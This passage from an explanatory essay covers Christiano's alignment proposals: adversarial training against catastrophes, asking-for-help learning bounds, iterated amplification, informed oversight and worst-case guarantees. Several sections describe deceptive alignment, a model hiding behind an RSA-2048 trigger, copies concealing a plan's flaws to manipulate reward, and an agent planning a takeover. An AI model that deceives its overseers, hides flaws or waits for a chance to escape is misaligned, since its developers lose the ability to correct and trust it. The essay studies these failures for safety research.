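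Hardening needs at most 1,048,576 runs to find the error, and as many again to check that correcting it did not create a new one. At a million runs per second, each search takes about a second. With 40 yes/no features, each search would take 13 days. With 60, far fewer than a single camera image contains, it would take more than 36,000 years.

### An adversary in place of the search

Christiano's most obvious replacement for the search is a second learner. The adversary B plays the role of the environment in a game against A, with the two taking turns. B chooses what A observes, and A chooses what to do. B wins if the resulting transcript is catastrophic, and A wins if it isn't. The procedure before each real episode is as follows:

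1. Set a counter to zero.
2. Let A and B play a game, which produces a transcript τ.
3. If τ is catastrophic, add it to A's training data with a reward of −1 and to B's with a reward of +1. Then return to step 1.
4. If τ is not catastrophic, add it to B's training data with a reward of −1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until B has failed N times in a row.

The developers choose N in advance. A win for B resets the counter, so A has to play N games in a row without losing after its latest correction. This is a form of *adversarial training*, in which developers look for inputs on which a model fails and then train the model on them.

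The hope is that B becomes good enough at the game that if it can't produce a catastrophic transcript, the real environment can't either. B has one advantage over nature because, unlike a flood, it deliberately aims at the dispatcher's weak points. But B also has to imagine whatever the world could contain, including equipment faults that no engineer has thought of.

Surviving N games is evidence only about the situations B tends to create. If B still had a 0.1% chance of winning each game, A would survive 1,000 games about 37% of the time. If B never creates floods, A can survive any number of games and still mishandle a flood.

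How much B improves on random testing depends on whether catastrophes cluster. Suppose the dispatcher fails whenever the tunnel is flooded and the backup power is off, whatever the other 18 features are. A quarter of all combinations are then fatal, so B wins almost at once, and the +1 steers it towards similar situations. In the toy case, only one combination is fatal. B receives −1 after every game until it happens on that combination, and it learns from each loss only that one more combination was harmless. Over 1,000 games, B would do no better than 1,000 random tests.

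Christiano wrote in 2016 that this approach has serious problems and that he didn't expect it to work on its own. But developers could apparently combine it with other techniques, some of which help the adversary.

### Whether a catastrophe-free policy exists

The hardening procedure relies on the assumption that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, no matter what the environment does. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on the 2019 republication of *learning with catastrophes*, called this assumption somewhat strong. It fails if the environment can do anything a computer could calculate and the oracle judges only what A observes. For any observation that the oracle would call catastrophic, such as a camera image of a flooded carriage full of passengers, some possible environment sends that observation whatever A does.

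Every policy fails in that environment, so A has no catastrophe-free policy to learn. The benchmark becomes empty, and hardening never ends because each search finds the same environment again and A cannot improve.

Shah saw two solutions. One is to assume limits on what the environment can do, for example that water in a tunnel never rises faster than a certain rate. The guarantee then holds only while those limits do, and the designers have to make the kind of assumption about the world that Christiano's model was meant to reduce. The other solution is to use an oracle that judges A's actions as well as the outcome.

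A reader, rmoehn, replied that Christiano had already chosen the second option, since his oracle sees actions and looks for a bad decision. Shah answered that he knew this and was asking what such an oracle would have to do in practice. He suspected that it would check whether the agent's actions were *knowably* going to cause something bad. The goal of training would then be what he called "robust corrigibility" rather than preventing every catastrophe. He thought the post should state that the oracle must be able to judge what an agent could have known, though he did not expect it to explain how. rmoehn agreed, and had earlier pointed out that an agent that had to prevent every catastrophe would spend much of its effort foreseeing and preparing for disasters and would neglect its main task.

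Once the oracle judges actions, a catastrophe-free policy exists if A always has at least one option that the oracle would accept whatever happens next. The dispatcher has such an option if it can stop the trains at the first flood warning and the oracle accepts this even when the warning turns out to be false. But if two trains are in danger and there is time to warn only one, an oracle that rejects both choices leaves the dispatcher no acceptable policy, so the oracle has to accept the least bad choice.

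This repair makes the guarantee narrower than the opening definition of a catastrophe as an event that must not happen even once, because passengers can still drown in a flood that nobody could have foreseen. The guarantee also depends on whose foresight counts. If the standard is what a human analyst could have known, a dispatcher that understands the city better can take a step it knows to be disastrous, and the oracle will approve the transcript. If the standard is what the dispatcher knew, the same step is catastrophic, but the oracle then needs a way to find out what the dispatcher knew.

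The oracle also reads one transcript at a time. If dispatchers in fifty cities all postpone the same repair on the same night, each transcript may look harmless, even though the fifty decisions together exhaust the supply of spare parts. The model cannot represent such a catastrophe unless an episode covers all fifty cities.

### Learners that can ask for help

In Christiano's model, all the judging happens before A acts. The commenter avturchin suggested training a second network to predict the oracle's verdicts, so that A could consult the prediction when there is no time to ask the oracle. A would also prefer plans that the predictor still accepts after small changes, which would exclude fragile plans such as a car drifting between two pedestrians. Ziegler described a similar arrangement on AXRP, in which a classifier filters a generator's outputs and the generator produces new ones until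 the classifier accepts one. But such a predictor can also have rare errors. If it was trained on 1,000 random situations in the toy case, there is a 99.9% chance that the fatal one was not among them.

Other researchers drop the restriction and let the learner ask for help while it acts. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) begins with a problem that no learner can solve by itself. An agent starts in a state where action a earns a reward of 1 each time. Action b takes it to a second state, called a *trap*, where it earns 0 forever. In another possible world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in has no safe way to find out, so every algorithm does badly in at least one of them.

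Kosoy's agent can hand over any decision to an advisor, who acts in its place while it watches. The advisor must be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and that in every state it has at least some small probability ε of taking an optimal action. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It repeatedly picks one according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. It drops hypotheses that become too improbable, which means accepting a small risk. Before each action, the agent checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.

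Kosoy proved bounds on the agent's *regret*, which is the reward it loses compared with an optimal policy, and on how often it delegates to its advisor. If H is the effective length of time over which the agent plans, regret grows no faster than H^(3/4), and the number of delegations grows roughly as H^(1/4). When H becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on regret grows 1,000-fold and the number of delegations only tenfold. The agent can therefore eventually perform much better than its advisor, who may only rarely choose the best action. But the theorem covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the regret bound grows faster than the number of hypotheses.

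In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) wanted a result for worlds in which the same situation never occurs twice. At each of T steps, their learner either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff of an action is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe. The product of all the payoffs is the probability of getting through all T steps. Regret is the mentor's probability of getting through all T steps minus the learner's. They wanted both regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks to approach zero as T grows. The learner never sees the payoffs, because in reality people see whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was.

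Instead of a list of hypotheses, the learner relies on *local generalization*: what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Write x and x′ for two situations, m(x) for the mentor's action in x, and μ(x, y) for the payoff of action y in situation x. The assumption is that, for some constant L,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · distance(x, x′)

This is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues proved that if a learner asks the mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1, which means that in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor would certainly avoid one.

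Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so asking in one section gives no information about the others. For example, suppose the situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 sections, and L = 1. The wrong action then carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000. If the learner asks 100 times in a million steps, it has to guess in at least 9,900 sections and is wrong in about half of them. Its chance of surviving all million steps is about 4 in a million.

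The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. Plaut and colleagues measure complexity by the VC dimension or the Littlestone dimension, two standard measures of how many arbitrary patterns of answers a class can produce. The result for the VC dimension also requires that the situations not be too concentrated in one place. Their algorithm mostly follows a standard learning method, which limits how often it differs from the mentor. It asks for help when the current situation is too far from every situation in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take, which limits how dangerous any one mistake can be.

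With n features, regret then shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a single feature, the rates are T^(−1/3) and T^(5/6). Plaut and colleagues concluded that if the learner can ask for help, any class of policies that is learnable without catastrophic risk remains learnable when that risk is present.

Local generalization plays the role here that the search plays in Christiano's procedure, and the toy case shows how much help it can require. The fatal combination differs from 20 harmless ones in a single feature, so a cautious learner would have to treat every new combination as unfamiliar and ask about it. In a million random situations it would meet about 645,000 different combinations and ask at least that many times. It would be safe, but far from self-sufficient. Such a learner needs little help only when danger varies smoothly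 with the features it can compare.

Christiano's standard also requires the agent to earn reward while avoiding catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) added reward in a world where actions have lasting effects and the agent never returns to the start. It compares the agent's performance on its own sequence of states with the mentor's performance on the mentor's sequence. An agent that falls into a trap at the first step therefore does worse than the mentor at every later step. Comparing the two from inside the trap would miss this mistake, because the mentor would be trapped too.

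They proved that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe throughout the earlier setting also gets nearly as much reward as the mentor in the new one. The learner never observes the payoffs, so its guarantee covers every payoff function that fits the assumptions, including ones that represent the chance of staying on a path as good as the mentor's. The result depends on this broad guarantee, because avoiding catastrophe in one particular world does not ensure a high reward there. Total regret is at most T + 1 times the regret for catastrophes, and the average loss per step approaches zero.

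Total regret and the number of questions now both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With ten features (n = 10) and constant factors ignored, the agent would still ask on about 53% of its first million steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledged that the bounds barely improve on constant asking when n is large, and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The algorithm also has to measure the distance between situations perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, something nobody has built.

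A mentor may not always be available, and *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a learner without one. The learner can only follow an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0, while following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy does well in the most familiar situation, and its reward changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, a learner that follows the policy at the first step regardless of what it sees can have an infinite expected loss. But caution doesn't help if every situation is very unfamiliar, because the learner can't find out whether the policy is excellent or ruinous there without risking ruin.

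Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut proved that a cautious learner's average loss per step approaches zero if situations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The learner acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, and only where its experience hasn't shown that acting does harm. The guarantee weakens exponentially as the number of features grows. It also requires that abstaining is always safe, so the learner has a catastrophe-free policy from the start. A train dispatcher may have no safe way to abstain, because trains already in the tunnel keep moving if the dispatcher does nothing.

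## Why Christiano thinks the two methods need each other

Christiano hoped that each method could supply what the other lacks. Learning with catastrophes needs a judge who can recognise a disastrous decision, even when a very capable system makes it, while iterated amplification needs trained models that stay well behaved on inputs they have never seen. In March 2017 he set out a plan for combining the two methods in reinforcement learning. He claimed that every agent in the process would be benign, his earlier word for aligned, and that the final agent would be as capable as any that reinforcement learning could produce. He had not formalised either claim and was unsure whether anyone could do so completely.

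### The induction

The plan alternates between two operations. The first uses reward learning and robustness to turn a slow, benign overseer into a fast, benign agent. Reward learning supplies the training objective, and robustness keeps the agent benign on unfamiliar inputs, though the agent may be incompetent on them. The second operation, amplification, turns the fast agent into a slower and more capable overseer. In Christiano's example, the person H gets an hour to think and can consult the agent thousands of times.

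If A₁ is the first agent, A₂ the second and so on, the process runs as follows:

H → A₁ → Amplify^H(A₁) → A₂ → Amplify^H(A₂) → A₃ → …

Christiano argued by induction that everything in this sequence is benign:

1. H is benign.
2. If an overseer is benign, reward learning and robustness produce a benign agent.
3. If an agent is benign, amplifying it produces a benign overseer.

The first two statements imply that A₁ is benign. The third then implies that Amplify^H(A₁) is benign, so A₂ is too, and the same reasoning applies to every later round. Statements 2 and 3 are unsolved research problems, so the induction's conclusion depends on solving them. Christiano also acknowledged that small error rates might grow from round to round.

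A "benign" agent here must behave well and also reject harmful decisions by its successor. A planner may write harmless transit plans only because it isn't clever enough to think of harmful ones. Such a planner could still approve a harmful plan from a more capable successor, and the induction would fail. Christiano later confirmed to a critic that an aligned agent, in his sense, must also judge a successor's decisions in a way that preserves alignment. The successor must be able to do the same for the agent after it.

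### What goes wrong without each part

Suppose the developers of the city's planner leave out robustness, and A₁ gives good answers on nearly all its training questions but pursues an aim of its own on some unfamiliar ones. Statement 2 is then false. H consults A₁ on questions nobody wrote in advance, so unfamiliar ones are likely to come up. If A₁ misleads H about which plans are safe, H rewards the wrong plans, and A₂ learns to produce them.

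Leaving out amplification causes a different failure. Christiano expected an agent's abilities to be roughly the intersection of what its overseer can do and what the learning algorithm can learn. A₁ is therefore faster than H but no more capable. If A₁ then oversees the next agent without amplification, that agent can do no more than A₁, and repeating this produces weaker and weaker agents. The developers could get a stronger planner by optimising for H's approval beyond the point where H understands the plans, but that brings back the problem of the rider survey.

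### Whether corrigibility would be enough

Rohin Shah questioned whether distillation needs special training against catastrophes. In the comments on *learning with catastrophes*, he suggested that even a corrigible agent with low capability would know enough to avoid catastrophes in practice. For example, a dispatcher that wants to keep its operators in control, and knows that water in a tunnel kills people, might stop the trains even if its training never included a flood. Shah still supported research on stronger guarantees, but he thought it could be fine to aim for corrigibility alone if those guarantees turned out to be too hard or required too many resources.

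Wei Dai replied that Christiano wanted more because powerful systems could do irreversible damage. Dai took this to mean that developers need training against catastrophes to get a corrigible agent in the first place, because otherwise an agent could look corrigible throughout training and do something malign after deployment. Shah agreed that this made much more sense.

Shah's original argument assumes that the agent is corrigible everywhere, but ordinary training is evidence only that it behaves corrigibly on the inputs it has met. The argument still has some force for failures caused by incompetence. An agent that really is corrigible probably doesn't need to practise every kind of flood, which fits Christiano's later decision to concentrate on malign failures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of the plan, doubts that training on human-labelled examples can readily produce corrigibility.

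### Why the judge needs amplification

A person may be able to judge the actions of a weak system, but a powerful system could do something catastrophic that looks harmless to them. Suppose the planner recommends new signalling software, and an analyst thinks it is a sensible way to save money. The software contains a change that disables the manual override under rare conditions. An analyst with many AI assistants could ask them to trace what each component does, which would give the analyst a better chance of finding the change.

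Christiano wanted the catastrophe oracle to be a team of people and AI systems that was more competent than the system in training. In 2018 he wrote that techniques for improving worst-case performance are much more likely to work when the overseer is significantly smarter than the model. He hoped amplification would provide such an overseer. He also thought safety researchers had been pessimistic about reliability partly because they imagined models much smarter than their overseers.

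Greater intelligence may not be enough, however, because the team also has to solve *informed oversight*, the problem of giving an overseer enough insight into a model's output to judge it correctly. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work that covers AI alignment, describes a strong agent B overseeing a weaker agent A. A produces an action y and receives the reward B(y). B wants A to do its best to maximise B's real utility, U(y). If B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, meaning roughly that A cannot predict the estimate's errors, then from A's point of view maximising B(y) amounts to maximising U(y).

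Suppose B gives a transit plan 70 points, but A knows about a flaw that reduces its real value to 40. A can collect 30 undeserved points by proposing the plan. B could be better than A at almost every other task and still miss the flaw.

Training may teach a weaker agent patterns that are hard to put into words, so the agent can know something its overseer doesn't. The overseer can study the same data, but its explicit reasoning may not recover everything the agent learned. Christiano gave the example of an agent that defends a computer network. An overseer can watch every bit that crosses an interface and still have almost no idea whether the traffic is harmful. His first example was an agent that has to make original art. If the agent copies an obscure picture, it may know this while the overseer sees only an attractive image.

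The overseer could give low rewards to any action whose good consequences it can't anticipate. This would be safer but would make the agent less useful. For example, an agent that has learned from thousands of past transit projects might correctly predict that an unusual plan will work. If the overseer can't see why, the agent has no incentive to propose it, and a rival developer with lower standards gains an advantage. The agent could also explain its actions, but Christiano doubted that rewarding it for convincing the overseer would create the right incentive.

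Christiano required that the overseer be able to work out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. The overseer might do this by probing the agent's behaviour in hypothetical situations, or by sharing parts of the agent's neural network so that both can draw on the same internal information. It doesn't need to understand every computation inside the model. Christiano considered this informed oversight a prerequisite for both halves of the plan. Without it, reinforcement learning rewards the wrong actions, and adversarial training can find a catastrophic action that the overseer doesn't recognise as catastrophic. Amplification gives the overseer more time and help, but that alone doesn't guarantee that it can work out what the agent knows.

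### Whether the argument is circular

A robust agent needs a strong judge, and that judge consists partly of copies of a robust agent. This would be circular if both were the same agent, but in the explicit sequence, each judge relies only on agents from earlier rounds.

| Agent in training | Judge | What the judge relies on |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | H alone | H is more capable than A₁ |
| A₂ | H with copies of A₁ | A₁ is benign |
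| A₃ | H with copies of A₂ | A₂ is benign |

The first round therefore needs a person who can judge a weak agent and a way to make that agent robust, because weak models can behave badly on unfamiliar inputs too. To make this easier, Christiano suggested in 2018 that developers could restrict the first agent to a small range of questions or use a weaker model, since worst-case guarantees may be more feasible in both cases. He also suggested that they might remove the person and begin with a simple, explicit core of reasoning.

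The approach may also be circular in another way, because the judge's own training ensures only that it does well on average, yet it must establish how an agent behaves in the worst case. Christiano's solution was to have the judge search repeatedly for an input that would make the current agent behave malignly. If the judge fails 10% of the time, it misses an existing malign input in one search out of ten, which doesn't mean that the agent is malign on 10% of inputs. If the misses were independent, the probability of missing six times in a row would be one in a million.

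A reader pointed out that the misses might not be independent. A judge could be good at testing every agent except the one that matters and still have an excellent average. Christiano replied that about half of the judge's tasks would be testing the current agent, so a judge that kept failing there would have a poor average. The reader then said that a typical guarantee from learning theory might still allow 1,000 wrong answers in a row. Christiano answered that developers would then have to run the test 1,001 times, which would probably still be a tiny fraction of the training. He added that they could also freeze an agent that seemed safe and test it for much longer.

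These replies depend on the judge being able to learn the search. Christiano did not expect success if developers simply asked the judge to find a malign input, and he considered finding a workable version an important research goal. If there is no way to train a model that someone can certify as benign, he wrote, "then we are just screwed anyway". The plan isn't circular in form, but it assumes that testing an agent for malign behaviour is not too much harder than the work the agent does.

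### Whether the two guarantees are enough

Another reader doubted that good average performance and the absence of catastrophes would add up to good behaviour. Together, the two guarantees score a policy roughly like this:

average performance − worst catastrophe

But the value of one decision can depend on the others. In programming, a wrong character matters a lot if the rest of the program is correct, but hardly at all if the program already contains a syntax error. If several copies of an AI system have to meet at the same place, whether one copy's choice is good depends on where the others go. The example of the fifty dispatchers who all postpone the same repair raises a similar difficulty.

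Christiano suggested judging each action by its marginal effect, meaning the difference it makes given what else the system does. He conceded that this can leave training stuck. If an agent needs to get three things right to win a prize and currently gets none right, improving one of them earns nothing. In his schemes, the overseer handles such cases and can reward the first improvement because it brings the prize closer. Training then depends even more on the overseer's understanding. Christiano added that catastrophe avoidance was meant to solve only part of the problem, by stopping a few decisions from becoming so important that they overwhelm the average.

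### Capability and cost

Christiano's second claim, that the process reaches the state of the art for reinforcement learning, answers his demand that a safe method be competitive. He listed three conditions:

- Amplification can get past every level of capability short of the maximum. For each such level, some agent below it has an amplified version above it.
- If one agent is at least as capable as another, it is still at least as capable after both are amplified.
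- Reward learning produces an agent at least as capable as the weaker of the overseer and the learning algorithm, even with robust training.

Suppose capability is measured on a scale from 0 to 100 and reinforcement learning can reach 80. The sequence then can't level off at 60, or at any other level below 80. By the first condition, some agent below 60, say at 58, has an amplified version above 60, say at 63. A sequence that keeps getting closer to 60 eventually passes 58. By the second condition, amplification then takes it to at least 63, and by the third, training preserves that gain.

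Christiano recognised that real capability isn't a single number. One planner may be better at estimating costs and another at predicting ridership. This matters for the proof because an agent could match the limit on one skill and fall short on another. The sequence might then approach the limit on both skills without ever overtaking that agent on the first. Christiano called his notion of capability a "leaky abstraction", and his argument is better read as a sketch than as a finished theorem.

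The process also has to be affordable. Christiano gave this formula for the extra cost of training:

slowdown from reward learning and robustness + (calls to the overseer per call to the agent × cost of each call to the overseer)

Christiano said he would be happy with an added cost such as 10% + 0.01% × 1,000 = 20%. Here, reward learning and robust training add 10%. The developers consult the overseer once for every 10,000 runs of the agent, and each consultation costs as much as 1,000 runs, so oversight adds another 10%. If they had to consult the same overseer once every 100 runs, oversight alone would add 1,000%, and training would cost about eleven times the original amount.

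Training a long sequence of agents could take far longer than training one. If every agent took equally long to train, a sequence of ten would multiply the training time by ten. If each took only 20% as long as the next, the earlier agents together would add 25% to the training time of the last one. Developers could also reduce training time by starting each agent from its predecessor's network.

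Christiano thought it plausible but far from certain that the overhead would shrink towards zero, which he required of a competitive method. Time spent on reward learning and adversarial training might make the agent more capable. And a further lesson such as "defer to human control" might not become much harder to learn as the agent's main work grows more complex.

### One agent instead of a sequence

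Christiano expected developers to prefer training a single agent A continuously while copies of A help define its reward. This would be more efficient and closer to ordinary practice, and the 2018 experiments used a similar arrangement. But the judge in each round would no longer rely only on an earlier agent, so the circularity would return.

A can then settle into manipulating the reward function, because the manipulated function rewards this behaviour. For example, H might ask copies of the planner whether its latest plan has any serious flaws. If the copies hide a flaw and H gives the plan a high reward, training makes both the flawed plan and the concealment more likely. Honest answers would have lowered the reward, so training does not push the planner back towards honesty.

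To prevent this, H could sometimes work without A, or consult an old version of it. Both remedies bring back part of the original sequence, though perhaps with less overhead. An old version helps only if it predates the manipulation. The single-agent version has another disadvantage if safe reward learning depends on slowing the learner down. With separate agents, developers can make sure that capability rises gradually from one to the next, but this is harder with one agent that never stops training.

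Christiano nevertheless put the chance that his basic strategy could eventually train benign, state-of-the-art agents at "perhaps as high as 50%". He thought the largest technical uncertainty was whether developers could make agents robust enough to avoid malign behaviour in general. The estimate covered only systems, or parts of systems, trained by model-free reinforcement learning. Developers would also need aligned versions of other components, and he thought systems that plan extensively with an explicit model of the world were a likely obstacle.

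### Low stakes and high stakes

By 2021 Christiano was treating the two halves as separate research problems. In *Low stakes alignment*, he divided alignment roughly into handling catastrophes and the low-stakes case, where no single decision matters much. Small changes to a train timetable might be low-stakes, but sending trains into a tunnel during a flood would not be.

Christiano also gave a formal version. Suppose a system makes T decisions. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can change expected utility, assuming that the system is aligned afterwards. Let k be the delay in retraining, measured in decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned model, within a constant multiple of

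ρ × k × √T

If ρ is 1, k is 100 and we ignore the constant, the loss over a million decisions is at most 100,000, or 0.1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it is at most a million, or 0.01 per decision. If a catastrophe is possible, ρ is as large as everything at stake, so the bound offers no protection.

In the formal argument, ρ is defined on the assumption that behaviour after each decision is aligned, so the total loss is the sum of the differences between what the system chose and what an aligned model would have chosen at each step. With a perfect objective, training can reduce this sum as new data arrives. Christiano argued that the lack of a proof for neural networks matters less than it seems, because anything that stops training from finding the best aligned model should also limit unaligned models.

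In the low-stakes case, distillation doesn't need separate protection against catastrophes, because developers can correct a bad copy before it does much harm. But the stakes are low only if no AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people, and a malign system might try to do so. AI could also still do harm when the stakes are low. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. Even there, the situation could gradually deteriorate if people couldn't understand what the AI systems were doing.

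Christiano chose to work on the low-stakes half first, partly because he could define it precisely and didn't yet know how to formulate the other half. He also expected progress on it to help with the other half, because a good training objective probably resembles a good specification of what a system must never do, and both are likely to depend on "knowing what the model knows". Informed oversight thus remained central after he separated the two problems.

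The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded in 2021, plans to handle catastrophes in a way that relies less on a judge reading transcripts. Its researchers want to analyse the algorithms inside a model to estimate how often it will cause a catastrophe, and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The estimator has to withstand adversarial pressure, because training could otherwise lower the estimate without making the model safer. ARC also lists an optional tool for checking whether outputs look good "for the right reasons", which addresses the same difficulty as informed oversight.

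## Three ways to improve worst-case behaviour

Even with a judge who recognises every malign decision, developers still have to find a model that never makes one, including on inputs nobody has tried. In February 2018 Christiano discussed three families of techniques for finding such a model: adversarial training, verification and transparency. The techniques were not new, and he did not work on them himself. He wanted to explain why he still had hope for worst-case guarantees.

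Part of that hope came from setting aside incompetent failures, which Christiano compared to security holes. A dispatcher that brakes erratically when a sensor breaks can kill people, and an attacker might exploit the fault, but such mistakes don't all push the world in one direction. Malign failures consistently push it towards whatever goals AI systems tend to pursue when something has gone wrong, so they could threaten humanity's survival without any other dangerous technology. Christiano also thought malign failures were less likely than incompetent ones, and perhaps avoidable even in the worst case.

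The rest of the hope depended on the smarter overseer that amplification might provide. If this overseer can tell from an input and an output whether the output is malign, developers have a concrete goal, which is a model that never gives an output the overseer would reject.

### Adversarial training

Some failures will probably remain however long a tester searches for inputs that cause them. Christiano illustrated this by supposing that it takes 2^N seconds to find the Nth failure. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, which is between 2^24 and 2^25, so a year of testing finds 24 failures. A second year finds only one more. If deployment amounts to a million times as much searching as the first year of testing, it will expose 44 failures, including 20 that the developers did not find in that year.

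The rate is invented, but the problem arises whenever each new kind of failure is much harder to find than the one before. Christiano suggested several ways to make the tester's job easier:

- The tester could use interpretability tools, which help people understand what happens inside a network, to look for likely failures.
- The overseer could count a dangerous line of thought as a failure, even if it leads to nothing harmful on the input at hand.
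- Methods from verification could guide the search and widen the range of permitted attacks.
- The tester could control some of the model's internal computation directly. For example, it might set the dispatcher's internal signal for "flood" without having to fake hours of camera footage. The developers would have to limit this power, because a tester who can set everything can make any model fail.
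- The developers could simplify the model's inputs. A water-level reading is easier to fake than a video.
- Amplification could make the tester more capable without changing its task.

At Christiano's rate, a tester a thousand times faster would find only about ten more failures, so an amplified tester would have to search more cleverly, not just faster. Christiano also mentioned that adversarial training might converge slowly or not at all, but he thought these problems were much less likely to be fatal.

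### Verification

Verification looks for a *certificate*, which is a proof that no input makes the system behave badly. A certificate can be far shorter than a list of all inputs. Take the dispatcher with 20 yes/no features again, and suppose that it calculates a score and stops the trains whenever the score exceeds 0.5. A flood adds 1 to the score, and each of the other 19 features changes it by at most 0.02. In a flood, the score is then at least

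1 − 19 × 0.02 = 0.62

so the dispatcher always stops the trains. This one line covers all 524,288 combinations that include a flood.

Proofs about real networks are much harder because the inputs pass through many layers of calculation. In 2018, exact methods could take hours to check one example and its close variations, even in a network with a few hundred internal units. Christiano thought this problem of *complexity* might be manageable if developers trained the model to be easy to verify. Proving only an easy property that the model satisfies by a comfortable margin, as the dispatcher does with 0.62 against 0.5, would also help.

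*Specification* seemed worse to Christiano. A proof requires an exact statement of what the system must not do, and nobody knows how to define "never act malignly" in terms of a network's inputs and outputs, whereas "stop the trains in a flood" is easy to write down. He had three ideas for addressing this, but thought none of them satisfactory on its own.

He first suggested using a learned model of the overseer as the specification. The certificate would then show that the fast agent never gives an output this model would reject. The model doesn't have to run while the agent is working, so it can be very slow. But the developers have to trust it.

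Amplification might extend that trust from one round to the next:

1. The developers start with a trusted model of the person H and use it to verify the first agent, A₁.
2. They combine the trusted model of H with copies of A₁. This gives them a trusted model of the next overseer, Amplify^H(A₁).
3. They verify A₂ against this new model and continue in the same way.

The first round is the hard part because there is no earlier round to help verify the model of H. For this step, Christiano suggested ways to make the first agent easier to verify, such as restricting it to a narrow range of questions.

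His third idea is for developers to prove that the model responds acceptably even when a tester can use attacks that no real input could produce. Such a proof would show that the model is safe, and it may be short. A tester who finds no bad input hasn't proved that the model is safe, because a complete proof by testing would have to list every input along with the model's acceptable response.

For example, suppose a network computes two internal values, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and does something dangerous if their sum exceeds 2.5. A tester who can set a and b independently can reach a sum of at most 2, which shows that the network is safe without examining any inputs. Now suppose the threshold is 1.5 instead. The tester can exceed it by setting both values to 1. But if the network always computes b as 1 − a, the real sum is always 1, so the attack is a false alarm. Letting the tester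 set internal values directly makes the search easier, but it can cause a safe network to fail the test.

Christiano pointed out that several standard kinds of proof correspond to an adversary with this sort of extra freedom. Developers might therefore not need a written specification. They would take an overseer who can recognise catastrophes, extend the overseer's judgement to the impossible attacks, and train a tester to find an attack that succeeds. If the tester failed, that would be a subtle kind of statistical evidence rather than a traditional certificate.

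### Transparency

Developers can also inspect a model's internals during training. Christiano explained the appeal with a story he admitted was weird. Suppose aliens simulated human evolution to train a mathematician, then took some people out of the simulation to solve alien mathematics problems. The people solve every problem faithfully, especially after the aliens spend a few generations removing everyone who refuses. If the aliens could see inside people's heads, they might discover that the people work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

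He thought transparency was much more promising for malign failures than for incompetent ones. He argued that gradient descent, which trains a network by adjusting its parameters a little at a time, can make a part of the network good at planning only if that part does something on the training data. A malign failure requires competent planning, so it has to use parts of the network that also run during training, where an overseer can study them.

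A dispatcher that would exploit a flood to take over the signals must plan the takeover with parts of its network that it also uses on ordinary days. Christiano thought that, in some sense, it must also be checking during training whether it has a chance to take over. An erratic response to a broken sensor, by contrast, may come from a part of the network that training never exercised.

With this argument, the overseer knows where to look but must still understand what is there. The check might occupy a tiny part of the network and would only return "not yet" throughout training. Christiano called the discussion "extremely subtle" and warned that it was easy to go wrong without being more precise.

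Amplification matters here because an overseer probably has to be much smarter than a model to understand deeply what the model is thinking. If amplification keeps the overseer that much smarter, methods that researchers develop now on models they can understand themselves could remain useful for much stronger ones.

Once an overseer has found a possible failure, the developers can create data to train the model not to fail that way. Christiano thought this required far better tools for finding failures than simply discarding bad models did. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate models are malign and a tool exposes 15 of them. Discarding those 15 reduces the malign share from 20% to about 6%. But if the developers repeatedly train models against the tool, they may remove only the failures it can reveal. Christiano advised developers to do this only if they had great faith in their methods. Otherwise,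 they should treat a potentially catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

### Triggers that no tester can produce

The most worrying case for all three techniques is a model that deliberately behaves well in training. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* calls a malign system *deceptively aligned* if it pretends to be benign during training so that it can cause harm later. Such a model might learn from its inputs what its developers want before training has made it share that goal. It could then do what they want for as long as they can change it.

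Christiano's *Worst-case guarantees*, an updated version of his survey, describes a model that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number from a public code-breaking challenge, and then behaves badly. The model can check proposed factors by multiplying them, but a tester has to find them, and nobody knew them when Christiano chose the example. A tester could therefore understand the model perfectly and still be unable to produce an input on which it fails. If someone later publishes the factors, the model will start to misbehave.

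*Relaxed adversarial training* makes the tester's task easier by requiring only a description of the dangerous inputs, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Christiano calls this description a *pseudo-input*. An amplified overseer then judges how the model would behave on inputs that fit the description.

Christiano wanted training to enforce *acceptable* behaviour, which is a weaker demand than good performance. A model can make an honest mistake or do nothing interesting and still be acceptable. Developers must be able to be happy with any model that always meets the standard of acceptability and earns a high average reward, and the standard must not make a hard task much harder. The model must also be able to behave acceptably on all pseudo-inputs fairly easily, and the tester must be able to find a pseudo-input that exposes an unacceptable model.

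Meeting either of these last two conditions makes the other harder to satisfy. If the tester may submit "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", no model can pass, because the description already assumes the failure. If the permitted descriptions are too narrow, the tester must again search for the factors.

### Hubinger's formalisation

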